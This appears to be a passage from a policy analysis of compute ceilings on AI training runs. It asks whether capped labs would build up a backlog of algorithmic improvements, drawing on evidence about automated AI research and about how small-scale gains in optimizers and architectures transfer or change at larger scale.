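Neither number deserves much weight. The authors had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year puts compute for experiments at nine times that for final runs, although the definitions may differ. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed.

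A further problem with the second estimate is that it sets research compute at a fixed fraction of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the regression. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices, which has little to do with experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

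Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even if the sceptics are right about near-frontier experiments, a ceiling might relieve the shortage of them for a while. Whitfill and Wu define the number of these experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, multiplied by a factor x for how well a lab can extrapolate from smaller runs. If results from runs a thousandth the size carry over perfectly, x is 1,000.

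Without a ceiling, the frontier run grows about as fast as the lab's computing power or faster, so the number of full-size experiments the lab can do stays flat or falls. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run stops growing, so if research compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a lab could do about 120 times as many full-size experiments after four years as at the start.

Researchers under a ceiling would therefore have plenty of experiments for improving the models they are allowed to build. But these experiments would all be small compared with the model they would build afterwards. In the previous section's example, the first unrestricted run is 625 times larger than any of them, and their value for that run would depend almost entirely on x, that is, on whether improvements found in small experiments still work at larger scales.

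### What automated researchers change

AI agents can now do part of the research, which adds to the labour term in the CES formula. They run on the same kind of chips as experiments. A ceiling on training runs doesn't restrict inference, the computing used to run a finished model, so a lab could use idle chips for agents that design, run and analyse small experiments.

This weakens the bottleneck argument when a ceiling doesn't limit how many chips labs have. The top speeds in the table apply only when compute is fixed. If a lab gets 100 times as many chips and splits them between agents and experiments in the same proportion as before, its research effort also rises 100-fold, whatever the value of ρ. Algorithms wouldn't improve 100 times as fast, because ideas would still get harder to find.

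The companies' own figures suggest that the shift has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, grades the company's research work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The article also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time, and that no measured area had reached AL5.

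All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. The count of agents also doesn't show how many were running training experiments rather than writing or checking code.

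OpenAI's comparable figure is less informative. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on agents remains low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

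Other evidence comes from projects that would presumably fit under most proposed ceilings. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. Anthropic's models also beat people with a fixed time limit on a task that involves speeding up model training. However, both are Anthropic's own tests, and the first included only two people.

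Choosing which experiments to run is harder to automate than running them. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and thought the company's survey of how staff use its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

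METR later had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". If that is accurate, labs already hold unpublished findings that would be useful to their rivals. A regulator would also find it very hard to measure how large a backlog of such findings a lab had built up under a ceiling.

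It is also unclear whether the agents have sped up progress overall. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its Mythos models starting a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems could accelerate progress without growth in staff or training compute. A lab under a ceiling would also have fixed training compute, so their calculation is a rough guide to how much automated researchers could add there. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling research effort has historically doubled algorithmic efficiency, and that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort in turn, an increase of about 15% per point.

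In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Agents would speed up research in a capped lab, but progress would still slow over time unless the lab added people or chips.

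Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the feedback weaker, but they expect the return per point to be rising. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. If gains are smaller in small runs, the feedback under a ceiling would probably be weaker.

The theory of automated research doesn't yet go much further than this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models the tasks in AI research as complements to work out when AI labour can replace human labour. It omits bottlenecks in experimental and training compute and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work.

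Agents might also fill the backlog with a different mix of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making inference faster, and least with work whose results take many, such as designing new architectures. That would limit the total gain. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by a factor of just under 2. Agents could keep reporting large improvements to their half while the total cost of training hardly changed.

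## Do improvements found in small experiments hold up at large scale?

Machine-learning researchers have long known that a method that wins in its inventor's small test often disappoints elsewhere. People who expect only a small backlog of improvements to build up under a compute ceiling rely mainly on this evidence. Some of it comes from retests of published ideas at about their original scale, and some from attempts to use an idea in a much larger run.

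In the best-known retest, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase. The unmodified model had 223 million parameters. With few exceptions, the versions shared the same settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve text prediction, performance on three other language tasks or English-to-German translation.

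The team checked whether coding errors or poor settings explained the disappointing results. It asked the inventors of 12 techniques whether the rebuilt code was correct, and all six who replied said it was. It also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best had an error of 2.265, still higher than the plain transformer's 2.182. Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or were developed in the codebase the team used for its tests.

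This experiment did not test larger scales, though. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so each run used roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP. A lab under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could test ideas in its own code with 20,000 times as much compute, so its list of promising ideas should contain fewer false positives than the published literature of 2021 did.

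In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 newer changes to the transformer on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six changes raised the average score on 12 standard tests, six lowered it and seven made no detectable difference. But four of the six improvements were only about half a point, and the unmodified model's own score ranged from 48.15% to 48.53% across three training runs with different random starting points. Testing 19 changes at the usual 5% false-positive rate also gives a 62% chance that at least one useless change will appear to help. After a correction for this, two of the six improvements remained.

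An improvement that was only luck can look like one that failed to scale. If researchers test twenty useless changes once each, the best will on average score nearly two standard deviations above the baseline. The gain disappears when they retest that change in a bigger model, but it would also disappear if they retested it at the original size.

### Gains that hold

Some of the ideas that passed the 2021 test are now widely used. SwiGLU, a small change to the function inside each layer, and RMS normalisation, a way of keeping signals at a steady size, are standard in the Llama and Qwen model families. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the model's parameters for each token, also did well in the test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, using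 about 10^25 FLOP, some 200,000 times the compute of the runs at Google. Developers changed these designs a good deal as they scaled them up, but the basic ideas lasted.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained only one baseline at that size, so an unlucky baseline run would have inflated all seven gains. Even so, the smallest gain is more than four times the run-to-run spread they measured at 1.2 billion. The ranking was much less stable, as the best change at 1.2 billion came sixth at 3 billion, and one with no detectable effect at 1.2 billion came first. At least over this small increase in scale, about two and a half times the compute, small experiments showed which changes helped but not which would help most.

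In 2026, AI agents started doing this kind of search. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let a coding agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster, and that these changes gave an 11% speed-up on a larger but still fairly small model. According to AI Productivity, each experiment lasted five minutes, and the agent worked on a 12-layer network before Karpathy tested the changes on a 24-layer one. The site adds that the gains stacked. The gains from the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined did not.

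The 20 changes together cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026). That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12, or an average of 0.6% per change. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce 35 winners among 700 trials, so the second test was necessary. It shows that the set works at twice the depth, but not which of the changes matter. Some of them corrected omissions in Karpathy's code, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words it draws on. A lab with more mature code would presumably have less to fix.

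### Gains that shrink

Until recently, nearly every developer trained language models with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter separately. Inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that their methods make training twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten rivals with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 20 to 160 tokens of text per parameter in the main tests. For each rival, the paper measured how many times as much text AdamW would need to reach the same error. At a fixed model size, this ratio is a compute-equivalent gain.

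In the main tests, the best rival's advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 for the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the advantage no longer showed up in benchmark scores, which averaged 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, one of the strongest rivals. The prediction from curves fitted to 16 runs is that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

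Weak baselines explain much of the gap between claimed and measured gains. Inventors of a new method tune it carefully but often run the old one with settings from an earlier paper. Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe. A new optimizer that doubles the speed of the copied recipe may therefore be no better than AdamW with a well-chosen learning rate.

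Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer. Short tests can also distort the comparison, because the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in a run as the learning rate falls.

Hardware can also distort comparisons between optimizers. Another 2025 benchmark ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text used for each parameter update. The other team apparently worked mostly with one to eight H100 chips and used small batches, which favour optimizers that average out noise. A cap on cluster size might therefore steer researchers towards optimizers that are not the best for large runs.

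Muon has done better in later experiments. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), it matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models of both 30 and 72 billion parameters. These runs used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than eight times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter run at which Wen and colleagues expected Muon's advantage to be gone. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), a modified Muon reached the same error as AdamW with about half the compute, also on large mixture-of-experts models.

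The two sets of results may be compatible. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrinks as the model grows but increases with the number of training tokens per parameter. Their prediction assumed 20 tokens per parameter. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that recent open frontier models train on several hundred tokens per active parameter, and the figure is about 670 for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model. Muon also benefits more than AdamW from very large batches. A gain can evidently shrink with one kind of scaling and grow with another, which makes it hard to predict from small runs.

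### Gains that need repair

The Muon optimizer spread quickly but needed changes. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in 2024, after it had done well in contests to train small networks as fast as possible. The proposed changes to a layer's parameters form a matrix that can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the change along each. Muon discards Σ and uses UVᵀ, so weak directions get as large a step as strong ones.

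In a matrix with p rows and q columns, a typical entry of the update UVᵀ is about 1/√max(p, q), so it shrinks as the larger dimension grows. If a lab widens a layer from 512 × 512 to 5,120 × 5,120 without changing the settings, each parameter moves about 3.2 times less per step. Multiplying the update by 0.2√max(p, q) fixes this by bringing the typical entry to 0.2 at any size. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes that this is close to the size of a typical AdamW update.

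According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, adjusted the scale of the Muon optimizer's updates and added ordinary weight decay before training its Moonlight model. Moonlight has 3 billion active parameters and trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10^23 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would therefore have allowed the experiment that showed that these changes worked.

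Attention can also make training unstable. For each earlier word, a transformer computes a score, and it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Two words with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%. If both scores grow tenfold, the first word gets 99.995%, and the model can barely learn from the second. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that growing scores can destabilise training with Muon, which motivated a remedy called QK-Clip. After each update, QK-Clip checks the highest score and, if it exceeds a threshold, scales down the parameters that produced it (*Motif 3*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2 used a version of Muon with this clipping. But when *MUON-RT* tested its own method by giving an existing model further training, the scores did not grow, and clipping made the results worse.

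Large runs also brought engineering problems. *Dion3* (2026) argues that Moonshot's success depended on several favourable circumstances, including how older training software happened to divide a model among chips, a method that newer versions have abandoned. The paper on the first mixture-of-experts layer reports that Muon made it harder in that layer to balance work among the experts, the sub-networks that share the tokens, although it had been expected to spread the work more evenly. Even so, open frontier mixture-of-experts models with disclosed recipes have adopted Muon as their main optimizer since 2025, while keeping AdamW for parts such as the layers that take in and produce words.

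Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needed a different kind of repair. In an ordinary transformer, a residual connection carries the signal past each layer unchanged, and the layer adds its contribution. Hyper-connections replace this single stream with several, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at DeepSeek in a 27-billion-parameter model and saw the error surge partway through the run. The mixing matrices multiply together from layer to layer, so small amplifications compound. At 14% per layer, for example, a signal grows about 2,600-fold over 60 layers. The researchers measured a peak amplification of about 3,000-fold.

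The fix requires every entry of the mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the signal does not grow out of control as layers are added. Because the software enforces the rule only approximately, peak amplification was about 1.6 instead of exactly 1.

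On a general-knowledge benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter baseline scored 59.0, the unstable version 63.0 and the repaired version 63.4. The unstable version beat the baseline on all eight benchmarks, so at this size instability removed only part of the gain. The repaired version's advantage in error shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek then used the repaired version in DeepSeek-V4. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what the mixing can express, so the repair may have removed some of the original benefit.

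A training recipe can fail at a larger scale even if it contains no new ideas. Marin, an open project whose developers include Stanford researchers, reused the data mixture and AdamW schedule of its 8-billion-parameter model to train one with 32 billion. Most of the recipe transferred, but after about 70,000 training steps the error began to spike. In a blog post, Mukherjee lists what the team tried, including clipping the updates, ignoring outliers, skipping the steps where spikes occurred, and using the Muon optimizer. According to Marin's log of the problem, QK-Norm fixed it. This method rescales the vectors behind each attention score to a standard length, which keeps the scores from growing too large. Researchers had proposed QK-Norm in 2020, but Marin had trained its 8-billion-parameter model without it.

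### Gains that vanish

HybridNorm changes where in each layer a transformer normalises its signals. It was one of two changes that still showed an improvement at 1.2 billion parameters after Zhao and colleagues corrected for luck. At 3 billion parameters, all three training runs with it collapsed. They attribute this to an instability that earlier theory predicts, in which normalising after part of each layer lets the variance of the signals grow with depth. The larger network had 28 layers instead of 24. They had deliberately kept the settings the same, so a retuned version might have worked.

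Hyper-connections also did badly in tests by Zhao and colleagues, lowering the benchmark score by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and making training collapse at 3 billion. DeepSeek reported gains in this size range for its repaired version. Zhao's team says its codebase did not allow the full method, which mixes the streams before each layer as well as after it. Someone who tested the idea only in that codebase would have rejected it.

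*Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding*, a more informal report, describes training 1-billion-parameter models without position encodings, which tell a transformer the order of the words. The error jumped during training and never recovered. The same thing happened in the same region of the run with a new random seed, while runs with even a small amount of position encoding were much more stable. The researcher guesses that the problem did not show up in the original paper on leaving out position encodings because its models were very small and partly trained on synthetic tasks.

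### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Poorly transferred settings are the easiest of these problems to fix. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization, or muP, from *Tensor Programs V* (2022). A unit in a neural network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. If those changes all push the unit's output in the same direction, it moves by about n × η per step. A learning rate that suits a network 512 units wide would move the outputs of a network 5,120 units wide ten times as far, possibly enough to make training fail.

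With muP, the lab divides the learning rate of such layers by the factor by which width increases, so that width times learning rate (n × η) stays the same, and applies matching rules to the starting weights and the output layer. It can then search for good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) tests muP for mixture-of-experts models with small runs, and uses the 0.2√max(p, q) factor to carry tuned settings over from AdamW to Muon. Newer rules also cover training length.

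Other researchers fit a rule to data. Wen and colleagues modelled the best value of each sensitive setting as

h = αN^(−A) × D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and the fit supplies the other four constants. They fitted it to models of up to 520 million parameters and checked it against a full search at 1.2 billion. The predicted settings gave an error within 0.003 of the best, about the smallest difference that they treated as an improvement. That was an extrapolation of only 2.3-fold in model size, however.

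These rules don't fix instabilities, but researchers can reproduce some of them in small models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduces two problems from large runs, including runaway attention scores, by training small models at high learning rates. Fixes used in large runs worked equally well in the small models. The paper also describes two cases in which an instability could be predicted before it appeared, from how internal signals grew with scale. Researchers under a ceiling could therefore stress-test many of their ideas in advance, but not for instabilities that nobody has yet seen or thought to provoke.

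### What repairs cost

An idea that fails at large scale but can be repaired is only delayed, so the length of the delay matters. Few teams publish how much time or compute they lose to failed scale-ups, but some figures are known.

| Idea | When trouble appeared | Repair | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters | Steps 2,800 to 3,500 | None tried | Three failed runs, probably a few hours each |
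| Hyper-connections at 27 billion | About step 12,000 | Constrained mixing | 15 months between the two papers; 6.7% more training time |
| Marin's recipe at 32 billion | About step 70,000 | QK-Norm | About a month after the team made the spikes public |
| No position encoding at 1 billion | Not stated | A trace of position encoding | At least two failed runs |
| Muon | At several sizes | Larger updates, weight decay, clipping | About a year from small contests to Kimi K2 |

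The 15 months are an upper limit, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of that time it spent on the problem. Marin needed only a month, partly because a remedy was already known. On this evidence, fixing one idea takes weeks or months, a small part of a four-year ceiling.

A lab emerging from a compute ceiling would have a harder job than any of these teams because it would face several problems at once. Suppose it puts ten ideas into its first large run, and the run collapses. If one idea caused the collapse, the lab can find it in about four more runs by testing half of the remaining ideas each time. If two ideas fail only in combination, the search takes longer. If the trouble appears only after tens of thousands of steps, as it did for Marin, each of those runs uses a lot of compute. A cautious lab would add ideas one at a time at intermediate sizes, which is slower but wastes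 less compute. It could also return to its old recipe, but Marin's experience shows that even this may fail after a fourfold increase in model size.

The evidence also lacks direct comparisons at the scales that matter most. The largest side-by-side comparison among these cases used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of a 10^24 ceiling. Above the ceiling, the evidence is mainly that developers have adopted the new methods. DeepSeek used Muon and constrained hyper-connections in a run of about 10^25 FLOP and reports faster and more stable training with Muon, but a developer has little reason to pay for a second run of that size with the old methods just to measure the difference. Adoption therefore shows that the ideas can work at that scale, but not how much they help.

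In the earlier worked example, ten small ideas are together worth a factor of 14, and the first unrestricted run is a 4,300-fold step in effective compute. If each idea's gain shrank as the best optimizers' gains did in Wen and colleagues' tests, from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold, 28% of it would remain on a logarithmic scale. The ten ideas would then be worth a factor of about 2.1 in the large run, and the step would shrink to about 660-fold. If they held up as well as Muon has in the 2026 comparisons, most of the factor of 14 would survive. Even the smaller step is about as large as the 625-fold increase in actual compute, which doesn't depend on any of the ideas working.

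## Are there ideas whose value shows only at large scale?

The optimizers and network designs discussed so far mostly kept their value or lost some of it as runs grew. Other ideas, such as the Transformer, become more valuable with scale, and a lab limited to very small experiments would have underrated the Transformer. If many ideas behave this way, a ceiling has two opposite effects on the size of a later jump. Researchers working under it will discard good ideas, leaving fewer to use when it lifts, but any such idea they keep would deliver much of its benefit in the first large run.

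### The gain as a function of compute

Because Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, a single figure such as 3x describes only one point on a curve. The scaling laws of the two methods determine the curve's shape. Suppose each method's error above the floor is a × C^(−b), with its own a and b. If a run with the new method uses C FLOP, the old method needs g × C to match it, where

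g(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/b_old) × C^(b_new/b_old − 1)

If the two methods have the same b, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger b, its error falls faster and the gain rises as compute grows. Small differences in b matter a great deal because b is small. The team measured b values of 0.067 and 0.089 for two real designs, which make the gain grow as C^0.33. The gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and after six such increases it is about 90 times larger.

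### What the small experiments measured

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Normalising signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it gave a 1.87x gain. The AdamW optimizer gave 1.67x over plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x over the 2017 method. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

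These gains shrank when the team combined them. Returning four components to their early forms should have lost a factor of 3.55, but the measured loss was only 1.33. Those four components account for nearly all of the gap mentioned earlier between the predicted gain of 21.7x and the measured 7.9x for the whole move from older networks to the modern Transformer. The team suspects that modern components work well together, so removing one does more damage than going back to the whole older set.

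The size of this shortfall depends on the measurement method. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33, and individual training runs give 2.7. If the ten small ideas in the worked example interfered with each other to the same degree, they would together be worth between 2x and 8x, not 14x. But a lab under a ceiling would discover this in its capped models, so the interference makes the backlog smaller without causing a surprise when the ceiling ends.

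The team then tested whether any gains grew with scale, and found a large one in the switch to the Transformer. The previous standard language network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, searching for the best learning rate separately for each design. The fitted value of b was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9x for Transformer runs of about 10^15 FLOP and 29x further up the range they tested.

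These numbers roughly reproduce the paper's extrapolation to 2023. At 10^15 FLOP, the early Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 divided by 1.33, or 5.9x. The paper's 2023 compute level, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about seven tenfold steps higher. At 2.1x per step, the gain reaches about 1,300x. The paper's figure is 1,309x, split between the Transformer as developers first sized it and a 2022 correction to how they divide compute between model size and training text.

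| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Correction to model sizing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The 352x is therefore not directly comparable with the 7.9x and 29x, which describe a modern Transformer sized by the corrected rule.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

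All the Transformers in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude in compute. It adds that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

The curves fit the data closely, but extrapolation magnifies any error in their slopes. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's b is 25% smaller or larger, with the measured result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain changes from 3,360x to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x. The LSTM-to-Transformer switch and the sizing correction still account for most of the total across that range. So the evidence that scale matters is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

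The slope for the LSTM may also be too shallow. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. Better LSTM settings at each size might have closed some of the gap.

Translation provides a rough check at larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues compared the training compute reported in the 2017 Transformer paper and estimated a gain of 20x to 50x. The best older English-to-French system used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a small Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18. A larger Transformer matched an older system that had used about 50 times as much compute. An earlier version of the extrapolation gave 91x for the compute level of 2017, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The extrapolation may therefore be two to four times too high at that point, although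 translation is a different task from text prediction and the older systems were not all LSTMs.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their study covers methods only up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning, and for mixture-of-experts designs it uses a constant gain of 2x taken from other papers. Forethought thinks 2x is too low. It cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20, and in both the gain rose with compute. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that studies understate the gain when they train both kinds of model on the same recipe, because mixture-of-experts models need more text per active parameter than ordinary ones. If the critics are right, Gundlach and colleagues underestimate how much progress depended on scale.

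### Does 90% of algorithmic progress depend on scale?

The popular version of this claim comes from *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's announcement of the paper. It attributes 91% of total efficiency gains at 2025 compute to the Transformer and the sizing correction, but does not mention that the percentage is on a log scale. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives a total gain of 6,930x by 2023, with close to 90% of the log gains depending on scale. In the latest version the total has fallen to 3,360x, but the share is still 88%. Shares on a log scale barely change when the total halves, so the stability of the 90% figure is little evidence that the estimate is precise.

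The 88% is also a share of what the team could reconstruct, which is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x it set out to explain. The team suggests that the missing factor could come from better data, errors in the slopes, better tokenizers (which split text into the units a model reads) or many small innovations it did not count. If none of that factor depends on scale, the share falls to 72%.

More importantly for a ceiling, the 88% includes all of the Transformer's gain, even the part that was already visible in tiny runs. At 10^15 FLOP, the early Transformer was 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Only the rise from 5.9x to 1,309x, about two-thirds of the log gains, needed more compute. Forethought also gives a comparison from the paper's earlier version, where the total gain by 2025 is 21,400x at frontier compute but only 155x if runs stay at 10^18 FLOP. On a log scale, half the progress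 would have been available to researchers whose runs never exceeded a millionth of the draft treaty's ceiling.

If the extrapolation holds, half to two-thirds of the reconstructed progress in pretraining efficiency came from using two ideas at larger scales. Because there were so few of these ideas, the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, gives the hypothetical example of developers who switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, the standard method would show a tenfold algorithmic improvement over a period in which nobody improved the algorithm.

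Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models trained on steadily growing compute. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the paper assumes a constant gain over those.

The worked example should therefore avoid double-counting methods already in use when the ceiling starts. Ho and colleagues' figure of 0.39 capability units per tenfold rise in compute comes from Transformers, so it already includes whatever the Transformer gains from scale. Only scale-dependent ideas that researchers find during the ceiling would add to the jump.

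### How fast would a ceiling lose its force?

If much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs, models under a compute cap should improve more slowly than the usual estimates imply. In Forethought's comparison, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months at the frontier. The fixed-compute rate is about 1.9-fold a year, close to the pace of the ten small ideas in the worked example. But almost all of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so later progress at fixed compute would have been much slower. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on run size would work better than earlier estimates suggested, and that the case for also banning algorithmic research is weaker.

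*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year, though its author claims no expertise in training language models. At that rate, four years under a ceiling would yield about a 2.9x improvement rather than 14x.

Better data could make up much of the difference. Epoch AI thinks data improvements explain a large share of measured progress, partly because developers now pay experts to write training material and use strong models to generate text for weaker ones. It notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Algorithms whose value depends on scale do not explain this well. A ceiling on run size would not stop most of the work on data. Epoch AI's best guess is that all software progress in training amounts to about 10x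 a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, so a capped lab might still improve quickly.

### Can researchers tell these ideas apart in advance?

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, sorted well-known advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent groups, which correspond roughly to scale-dependent and scale-invariant. The compute-dependent group includes the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and two ways of making attention more efficient. The compute-independent group includes rotary position encoding and layer normalisation. They estimate that the compute-dependent advances mostly gave larger gains, up to 50x for the Transformer, compared with less than 2x for each compute-independent advance.

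They then tested some of these methods on two versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows each method's compute-equivalent gain over the same model without it, so a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
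| Sparse attention, which looks at only some earlier words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods look harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one, as the classification predicts. A lab that tested them only at 50 million parameters would have dropped them. But neither shows a benefit at either size, so the experiment doesn't confirm that they help at scale. Sanderson and colleagues put multi-query attention in this group mainly because it makes a finished model faster to run, which is a different kind of benefit.

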